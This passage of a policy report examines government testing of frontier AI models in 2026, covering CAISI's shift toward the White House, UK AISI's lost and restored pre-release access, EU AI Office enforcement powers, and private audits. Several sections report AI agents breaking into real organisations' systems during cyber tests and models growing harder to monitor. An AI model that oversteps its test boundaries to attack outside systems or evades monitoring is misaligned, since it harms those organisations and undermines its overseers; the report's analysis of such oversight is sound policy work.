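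Control of CAISI was also shifting. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. An unnamed Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. If so, the invitation came around April, before the halt to publication, and Cairncross's intervention in June looks less like an intrusion on another department. However, a Commerce official has an obvious interest in presenting the department's loss of control as voluntary.

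On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted anonymity to protect current staff. CAISI still had no permanent head.

An office closer to the president might help if CAISI's problem in June was that nobody with power had to listen to it, and some people think it could also bring more money. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Publication would normally limit that risk, because outside scientists could spot inconsistencies in a report, but CAISI no longer publishes its findings.

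Cairncross soon lost his own job. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reported in November that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would succeed him. She needs Senate confirmation, and MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reported on 23 November that Clayton would fill the post until then. The executive order requires the NSA director to consult the national cyber director about the threshold, so for now the NSA director must consult Clayton, another intelligence chief.

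### Why the published budget ratios differ

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. The Associated Press puts this at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, and *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo using mid-2025 figures, puts it at roughly one-tenth. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million and says UK AISI has almost six times as much.

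The extra $5 million is half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. At the memo's exchange rate of about $1.25 to the pound, UK AISI's £66 million a year comes to $82.5 million. That is 8.25 times CAISI's appropriation and 5.5 times its appropriation plus the loan. A slightly stronger pound would give Transformer's figure. The lower ratio better reflects what CAISI can spend this year, but because the loan runs out, the higher ratio better reflects the funding it can count on. If Britain spreads its additional £120 million evenly over four years, the gap will grow by roughly half.

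Transformer says that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. UK AISI has roughly 100, which implies about 30 at CAISI, and the Associated Press mentions departures since. The remaining staff may be very good. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that many people rate CAISI's technical talent among the strongest in Washington.

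Classified testing makes the shortage of money a bigger problem. Secret test questions are safest on the government's own machines, but the government then has to host the model and stop other states from stealing it. The Federation's memo proposes a secure computing cluster for this, disconnected from other networks. The cluster could be fairly small, as outside researchers suggest that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough. But the memo puts setup costs for the enlarged centre at $155–275 million and running costs at $67–155 million a year, with 80 to 150 technical staff. Even the low end of those running costs is more than six times CAISI's yearly appropriation.

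### The argument over secrecy

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. Leaked questions would spoil the test, and detailed results could help an attacker choose a model. A company might tune its model to score just below a published threshold. The NSA may also want to build tasks from flaws and methods it learned through spying, which it could never put in a public test.

Semafor's *View*, a column by its technology editor, adds that the scheme's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming, for both attack and defence, which the government would want to keep private anyway. It also argues that the science is too immature for there to be much to hide yet.

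Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that some details should stay classified but argues that the government could publish the rest. Without seeing the criteria, outsiders can't judge whether the evaluators are competent or their assumptions sound. They may also suspect that a model passed because of favouritism or failed because of a political grudge, as some did over Mythos and Fable.

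Classified testing also prevents anyone outside the scheme from comparing its scores with CAISI's public ones. UK AISI could make the comparison only if the US shared the test. Outsiders cannot see whether the NSA finds and corrects flaws in its benchmark.

The government has strong reasons to keep the questions, the exact threshold and the detailed results secret, but only weak reasons to withhold the framework, which it hasn't classified. The White House could publish the procedure, the names of the models reviewed and the number of days evaluators had with each, and an attacker would learn almost nothing useful.

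### Independent assessors and the bills in Congress

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. UK AISI also writes and marks its own tests, but it publishes many of its methods and has no power to put a model in a legal category.

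Liu proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would keep the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, since the order gives none.

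This would answer the common objection that outside testers lack security clearances. But these centres depend on government sponsors, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. Though they would probably catch technical errors, they might hesitate to tell an important client that its whole approach was wrong. An extra assessor would also need time, and the window is at most 30 days.

Several bills would change CAISI's position or the testing regime around it:

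| Bill | What it would do | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Put CAISI and its present tasks into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST | The House Science Committee marked it up in late June |
| Great American AI Act | Authorise $100 million, move CAISI out of NIST and have it license private auditors | A discussion draft, not yet introduced in July |
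| American AI Security Act | Make NSA review of covered models compulsory before release | Introduced on 10 November and now before two House committees |

The AI Security and Innovation Act is the most modest. Its $20 million is the maximum House appropriators allow, and a procedural rule stopped members from offering amendments to raise it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted in Transformer, expects CAISI to do much the same work "a little bit better" with that money. Putting CAISI's duties into law might matter more than the extra money, because an administration would then find it harder to sideline the office.

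The American AI Security Act goes much further. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. It would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but if the government missed its deadline, they could release it anyway.

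That deadline would protect companies from indefinite delay but could let a dangerous model through if the testers were short of staff. The bill would have the Commerce Department write the regulations and the NSA conduct the reviews, which would partly separate the two roles Liu wants to keep apart.

Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January will lapse. Democrats take control of Congress that month. They have complained that the administration defers too much to technology companies and may be keener on compulsory testing, but they would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

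## The UK's loss and recovery of access in autumn 2026

The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, also affected which models British testers could access. In September 2026, Politico reported that the office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. By mid-October, a British minister had announced that the institute was testing the latest models. Most of what the public knows about the weeks in between comes from unnamed officials.

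### From Mythos 5.1 to the minister's speech

On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had both Mythos and Fable before release. But by August, the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of Financial Times reporting.

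On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners, all of them American. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic declined to explain the decision but said it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad as quickly as possible. An unnamed British source told the Financial Times that some officials suspected an American request was behind the decision, though nobody had confirmed this. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

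The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, gave its account in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee. Byrne had written on 7 September to demand a meeting, without mentioning Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes de Zoete as writing that Anthropic had made clear when it released Mythos 5.1 that "no organisations outside of the US had access". He also pointed to the test of Astra. His letter is the best official evidence that the institute missed a model, but the passages the press quoted don't explain why.

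On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico's report followed two days later, citing a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. The official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before companies shared models with partners. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the official as calling this "our policy with every new frontier model".

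That is hard to reconcile with the institute's early access to Astra a few weeks earlier and to Mythos in April. US agencies may have finished reviewing those models first, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied. The office had intervened in releases before. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that in June the office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

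A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. On the record, the British government said only that the institute was still working closely with the US government and the companies. The accounts of three unnamed people, including an official from each government, are decent evidence that the White House made the request, but much weaker evidence of what it covered. None of the reports establishes whether the institute saw Opus 5.5, Sol or Luna before launch.

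The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in a speech at Imperial College London that Britain had been working with the US government and the developers to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release (The Tribune, *Build machines that serve us*). The talks had run from a gathering hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. Narayan confirmed that the institute was now testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

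Infosecurity Magazine reported that testing had resumed, but Narayan's word "retain" implies that it had never stopped. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. Politico's report and the Telegraph's were exactly 17 days apart, so the figure measures how long the restriction was publicly known. The restriction itself may have lasted longer. Mythos 5.1 came out 41 days before Narayan's speech, and any pre-release test would have had to start even earlier.

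### What is known of the restored terms

Narayan named only one model, Google's Argon. Google wasn't one of the two companies in the reported request, so his announcement doesn't establish that Anthropic and OpenAI are again sharing everything they did before. He also didn't say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1.

The arrangement is still voluntary. Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV Profit, describes the change as reversing a US policy that required White House approval first. If that is right, British testers may no longer have to wait for the Americans to finish. But the public accounts leave out how many days the institute gets with a model, whether developers remove the safeguards for it, and whether the US set conditions on how the results are used.

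Narayan said he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models. When asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### What a missing model does to a series of tests

Missing Mythos 5.1 was especially bad for the institute because it had good reason to check whether the model behaved better than its predecessor. Mythos 5 had taken nearly all the actions against outsiders in the institute's July cyber tests.

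Those July tests also show the value of a second evaluator. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations. UK AISI found harmful actions in 10 of 122 runs. The two rates aren't comparable, partly because the institute's agents had open internet access, but a second evaluator who sets up tests differently may see behaviour the developer missed. If only American agencies test a model and they publish nothing, the public has to rely on the developer's account.

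Testing a model after its release is still partly useful. Evaluators usually plot models by release date, so a result obtained two months later can still be plotted correctly. But it comes too late for the developer to fix a fault before launch. Some fixes take a day, while others, like Anthropic's restructuring of its defences in 2025, take much longer. A late tester may also get only the public version, which still refuses some requests.

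If an institute never receives a model, the trend it measures may be wrong. In the invented timeline below, an institute measures the longest hacking task that each model can complete. For the best models, that length doubles every four months. In September, the developer of the best model withholds it, and the institute tests a weaker model from another company instead.

| Month | Best model released | Best model the institute tests |
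|---|---|---|
| January | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| May | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| September | 8 hours, withheld | 5 hours |
| Next January | 16 hours | 16 hours |

In September, the institute fits an exponential curve to its three results. The length appears to have grown from 2 hours to 5 in eight months, so the estimated doubling time is

8 / log₂(5/2) = 6.1 months.

The curve predicts that next January's best model will manage tasks of about 8.5 hours, but the real figure is 16. When the institute tests that model, the institute's results jump from 5 hours to 16 in four months, a doubling time of 2.4 months. Ministers would first hear that progress had slowed and then that it had sped up sharply, although the pace had not changed.

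Most of the error comes from treating the weaker model as the frontier. If the institute had left September blank, its other three results would have given the correct doubling time of four months. However, leaving a gap is harmless only while the trend is steady. If the withheld model had managed 20 hours, the institute could not have known.

De Zoete partly answered this by writing that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". The institute could track the best performance over time without testing every model, and with Astra it had at least one of the strongest models of that month. But without testing both models, it couldn't tell whether Mythos 5.1 was better than Astra at hacking.

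### A legal duty to give access

Parliament was pressing for compulsory rules before Politico's report. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September. In her letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, the Joint Committee on Human Rights warned that regulators couldn't test some systems in advance or block their release. It suggested that high-risk systems might need approval before launch, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026).

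Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee got its meeting with the institute on 13 October, when it also questioned Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI about how they work with the institute. On 18 November the committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists "Lack of statutory powers for model access" among ten gaps in British safeguards.

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would create a regulator, separate from the institute, that could require independent checks of safety claims and delay or prohibit deployment (Society for Computers and Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and the institute would supply technical evidence. Keeping the institute out of enforcement makes sense,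 because companies have shown it prototypes and internal documents that they might hesitate to show a body that could ban their products.

The main difficulty is that the obstacle in September was reportedly the US government. A British legal duty would have forced Anthropic and OpenAI to choose between breaking UK law and annoying the White House. The UK would still be better off than it is now, because a company can more easily decline an informal White House request if it can cite a legal obligation. But the US could respond with a binding order, as it had already used export controls against Anthropic's models in June. An American company facing conflicting US and UK requirements would probably obey the US.

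Some developers may not oppose compulsion in principle. OpenAI has called for mandatory safety requirements and independent assessment, though TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points out that rich companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than smaller rivals. Supporting national regulation is also very different from agreeing that a foreign government should get a model before release.

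### Conditions on sale, agreements and other models

A narrower law would make access a condition of selling a model in the UK. It would be easier to enforce than a general duty, because the government could block sales without having to force a foreign company to provide access. It would also have covered Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna if their developers wanted to sell them to British customers at launch.

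It would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which had no British customers at release. A developer could also respond by launching in Britain later than elsewhere. British officials were already worried about the economic harm of falling behind in access to the best models, according to Minval Politika, so developers might doubt a threat to keep those models out. The EU has powers to demand access and a much larger market to back them up.

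The government has put more effort into agreements with other countries. In April, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). AISI announced a deeper partnership with its Australian counterpart in May and published a joint statement with Germany in June.

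These partners can share methods and staff time, but they can't supply Mythos or GPT-6. Only an agreement with Washington would address September's problem. The October understanding seems to be such an agreement, though a fragile one. A written version could let the Americans go first but cap their head start at a fixed number of days before launch. Britain would then know when its own testing could begin, and the US would keep the early look that its official said it wanted. Middle powers could help by making the same request jointly, since a developer would find several markets harder to ignore than one.

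The remaining option is to depend less on early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute has plenty to offer beyond pre-release testing, such as helping to build a British industry of AI assurance firms and leading research on verification and on tracing what agents do. Any move away from pre-release tests would free staff for this work. The institute could also test more released and open-weight models without needing anyone's permission.

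This would protect the institute from another sudden loss of work, and its tests of open-weight models have already been useful. But those models have recently trailed closed models at hacking by several months. Ministers would learn what attackers can download today but get little warning of what comes next. The tests also wouldn't cover a model like Mythos 5.1, which its developer neither sold widely nor released for download.

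A duty tied to British sales looks like the most useful of these remedies, provided Britain also gets a written agreement with the US covering models that never go on general sale.

### The government's position

Since early 2025, ministers have moved away from making testing compulsory. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told The Times that the voluntary testing agreements would become mandatory and that he was confident Trump wouldn't object (Transformer, *The AI Security era has begun*). In July, an MP who asked about statutory powers for the institute was told that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In a Lords debate in January 2026, a speaker complained that the promised rules for the most powerful models had stalled (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

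In his October speech, Narayan told developers not to release systems they couldn't control, but he didn't announce a power to check whether they complied. He promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Neal Swaelens, who runs the firm Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that the effect would depend on how the rules defined an incident and which organisations they covered. Even under strict rules, the government would find out only after something had gone wrong, whereas access before release might let it prevent the incident.

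Burnham relied only on persuasion in his 30 November response to the institute's letter. Governments by convention reply to select committee reports within two months, so Byrne's committee should get an answer on a legal right of access by mid-January 2027.

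## The European AI Office: an evaluator with legal powers

The European Commission already has the kind of power over AI developers that British MPs want for the UK. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. These developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building such a model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents.

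The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's powers to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines began only on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In the year between, it could do little about a developer that ignored its duties. The Commission has since sent binding questions to dozens of companies, but by early December it had not published any evaluation of a model under the new powers.

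### From a question to a fine

The Act gives the Commission five main tools:

1. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a model that may pose a systemic risk.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
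3. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, and the Commission can demand access to it.
4. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
5. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes. For a company with sales of €50 billion, the ceiling would be €1.5 billion.

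The AI Office can evaluate a model only on one of two grounds, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can check whether a developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient. Or it can investigate the systemic risks of one of the most capable models, "in particular" after an alert from the panel, which implies that it can also act without one. In either case it must first consult the AI Board, made up of member states' representatives. A developer risks a fine simply for refusing access.

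The AI Act doesn't require developers to wait for the AI Office to test a model before they release it. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the European Commission's technical discussions with developers as "a first tool of choice" and says the Commission may use its powers where those discussions aren't enough.

### How an evaluation would work

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the detailed rules. To get access, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies the technical means, the parts of the system it wants and the deadline. It can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the machines that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during testing. The access can match or exceed what the developer's own employees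 have. The Commission can also set a minimum speed, so that a developer can't provide a connection too slow for testing.

On paper, this goes well beyond what UK AISI gets by asking. One provision also addresses a problem CAISI faced when it had to send private test questions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. The Commission can require a developer to turn off any logging of its tests, to the extent needed to keep the evaluation confidential. If the developer complies, held-out questions stay secret even when the tests run on the developer's own machines.

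The Commission can appoint outside experts to test models. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, or directly from the scientific panel. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers or staff with any developer, and any contracts between the expert and a developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer whose model is being tested can object to the choice in writing.

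These independence rules are sensible, but they could leave the Commission few evaluators to choose from, because experienced private evaluators tend to have such contracts. Irregular, for example, was Anthropic's testing partner in the exercises in which Claude broke into three organisations. The regulation requires the Commission to consider such contracts but does not automatically disqualify evaluators who have them, so the Commission will have to decide how much independence to give up for experience.

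A developer facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission must impose the fine within five years of the conduct, but each new investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

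The regulation sets no minimum length for an evaluation and doesn't require the Commission to publish its findings, so a short test with unpublished results would comply.

### The people behind the powers

In June 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. By the start of August, the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together had 71 people. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission expected to add about 40 posts across the two units during 2027.

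UK AISI has over 100 technical staff, whose main job is testing. The AI Office's 71 people must also check documents, answer legal questions and enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the 71 are the right people to count, the new posts would bring the total to about 111 by the end of 2027, still some 50 below the recommended minimum for 2030.

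The Office also gets outside help from a scientific panel of 60 members, which held its first meeting in the summer. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who co-led the World Internet Conference's survey of 24 countries. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the lead scientific adviser. The Office has put technical assistance on AI safety out to tender, and the European Commission says one part of the contract covers the safety and security of AI agents.

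The Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests in the International Network's third joint exercise, but those tests used open models that anyone could download. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models in September 2026, so that it wouldn't have to rely on developers' claims alone. Until these are ready, it can make little use of its right to demand a model's weights.

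### What the Code of Practice standardises

For now the Office depends mainly on tests that developers run or commission. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed.

Under the Code's safety chapter, companies write two kinds of document. A framework describes how a company manages serious risks across its models. A model report covers a single model, and the company sends it to the AI Office around the time of release. It describes the model and its expected uses, gives evaluation results with sample outputs, and explains the safeguards. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators and the company's argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

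Under the Code, developers must try about as hard to elicit a model's capabilities as a realistic attacker would, and must give the model tools like those it will have in use. A single refusal therefore doesn't count as proof that the model can't do the task.

Developers must also bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar in safety to one already assessed, or they have searched properly and found nobody suitable. The second exception is easy to abuse unless someone defines "suitable". The AI Office has started to do this by planning a system that scores evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It put a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published its response in October, in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

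The Code doesn't prescribe the tasks, the token budget, the number of attempts or the scoring rule, so two developers could follow it and still submit reports that nobody can compare. In a hypothetical case, companies A and B test equally good models on the same 40 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. Both models always solve 10 tasks, never solve another 15, and solve the remaining 15 one time in five.

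Company A counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. On average its model will solve

10 + 15 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 23.4 tasks, or 58.5%.

Company B reports the average success rate over all attempts, which comes to

10 + 15 × 0.2 = 13 tasks, or 32.5%.

Both methods are defensible. The first describes an attacker who keeps trying, and the second shows how reliable the model is. But an official comparing the two reports would think that A had built a far more dangerous model.

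The AI Office could fix this problem without testing either model. Under Article 91 it could ask A for the result of every attempt and calculate the average itself. If A and B had each used their own secret tasks, though, documents alone would not make the two scores comparable. The Office would have to give both models the same tasks, which would require access to the models.

#### How much risk is too much

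Developers also keep a good deal of control over what counts as unacceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words like "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. Several companies measured their risk partly against their competitors', so they could all lower their standards together.

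The low totals need careful interpretation. The standard comes from industries with decades of practice, and a company that copied all of its rivals' best commitments would still have scored only 54%. The study also marks only what companies wrote down, and a company may be more careful than its documents suggest. Vague wording is still a problem for a regulator. If a company promises to pause when a risk becomes "severe" but never says how it would know, the AI Office will struggle to show that the company broke its promise.

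In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Office can't properly hold developers to account for decisions such as what makes an evaluation conclusive or when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers disclose these decisions without telling them what to decide.

That would help readers see that A and B had scored their tests differently, but not which model was better at hacking. Requiring every developer to run a small common test with fixed settings, alongside its own tests, would do more to make results comparable. Developers could still choose everything else.

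### The requests sent so far

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which can't be right if Borak had already reported them. The later date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests, which she published that weekend, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*.

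Some of the requests concerned copyright and training data, and the others concerned safety. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the safety requests covered how developers protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do about those evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release.

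The question about recommendations is particularly useful because the AI Office can demand the whole list, not only the faults a company chooses to describe. But the Office hasn't published the answers or the names of the companies it asked.

The Commission then sent a second set of questions, this time to OpenAI and Anthropic, about the models that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the questions went out on Friday 6 November. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission contacted the companies in October. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports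 that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said the Commission had to ask because, although both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, it had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. That seriously limits Article 91, because the threat of a fine for hiding information can't make a company report something it never noticed.

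The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

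Proceedings would raise the question of whether the Act covers these incidents, since they happened during testing and the Act exempts some research and development. But Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that arise from developing them, and Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to do that. If the exemption applied, the AI Office would have little say over the internal tests in which some of the year's worst incidents took place.

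### Five months to get Mythos

The EU took far longer than UK AISI to get access to Mythos, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, another model with strong hacking abilities, in May, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced nothing definite.

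At the end of May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. It had told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share the model, as Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reported in June. Despite the headline, the EU didn't get access until about three months later. In the meantime, Anthropic and the Commission argued over what kind of access ENISA would get, and the White House restricted foreign use of Mythos while they were talking.

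On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) called this a partial success, because ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

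The EU obtained access to a Mythos-class model through ENISA, but no public statement shows that the AI Office has access. The difference matters because ENISA helps Europe defend its computer systems and has no power to order changes to a model. ENISA supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, so its findings may well reach the people who do have that power, but the Commission hasn't said whether they will. ENISA's access came from negotiation rather than an Article 92 decision.

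### Does legal power bring access and skill?

In May, EU regulators still depended on companies volunteering access despite the AI Act, as The Decoder argued at the time. The Commission had no power to compel anyone until 2 August, so the months after that date are a better test of how well legal power works.

The results so far are mixed. The Commission has asked more than 30 companies questions they can't safely ignore, which no British minister could do. ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the powers began, and the prospect of a binding request may have helped Anthropic decide to allow it. But the talks had been under way since the spring, and Washington had eased its restrictions in the meantime, so the timing could easily be a coincidence.

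Mythos 5.1 is stronger evidence that legal power is not enough. The Commission had its full powers and ENISA was refused the model, yet the Commission announced no demand for access. It may have thought the law was against it, because Anthropic first released Mythos 5.1 only to American partners and could argue that the model wasn't on the EU market and so wasn't covered by the Act. The Commission may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. UK AISI, which had far more experience of testing such models, also went without Mythos 5.1 that month. The White House wanted to go first, and neither the Commission's legal powers nor UK AISI's expertise helped them much.

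Sixty experts joined the scientific panel and 20 organisations were chosen for the workshop on evaluators, so people who know how to test models evidently think the Office is worth their time. But advising a regulator a few days a year is a much smaller commitment than working for one. UK AISI did not have legal powers as a draw, and built its team with high salaries and exemptions from the normal hiring rules.

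The opposite worry is that a regulator without enough testers will end up checking only whether developers have filled in their forms properly. An open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, Pour Demain and others, which Uuk summarises, makes this argument. The most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the letter calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results. This worry seems right to me about the Office as it stands, although the letter also calls for the Commission to use the powers it already has, including fines and removing models from the market.

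The Office could start with one hacking test from a developer's model report. It could rerun the test under Article 92 with the same tasks, token budget and number of attempts, then run it on a rival's model. Forty people could manage that, especially with a few outside experts. The work would show whether the developer's score can be reproduced and give the Office its first comparison of two companies' models. The Office would also have a completed round of testing to learn from, which it doesn't yet have.

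## Leaving the testing to outside auditors

A government that can't hire enough testers can have developers bring in private auditors instead. An audit is broader than an evaluation because the auditor checks whether the company's safety claims are true and whether it follows its own rules, and may also test its models. The government sets the terms and checks the auditors. In 2026 the White House, Illinois and California each adopted part of this arrangement.

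### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
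3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any faults.

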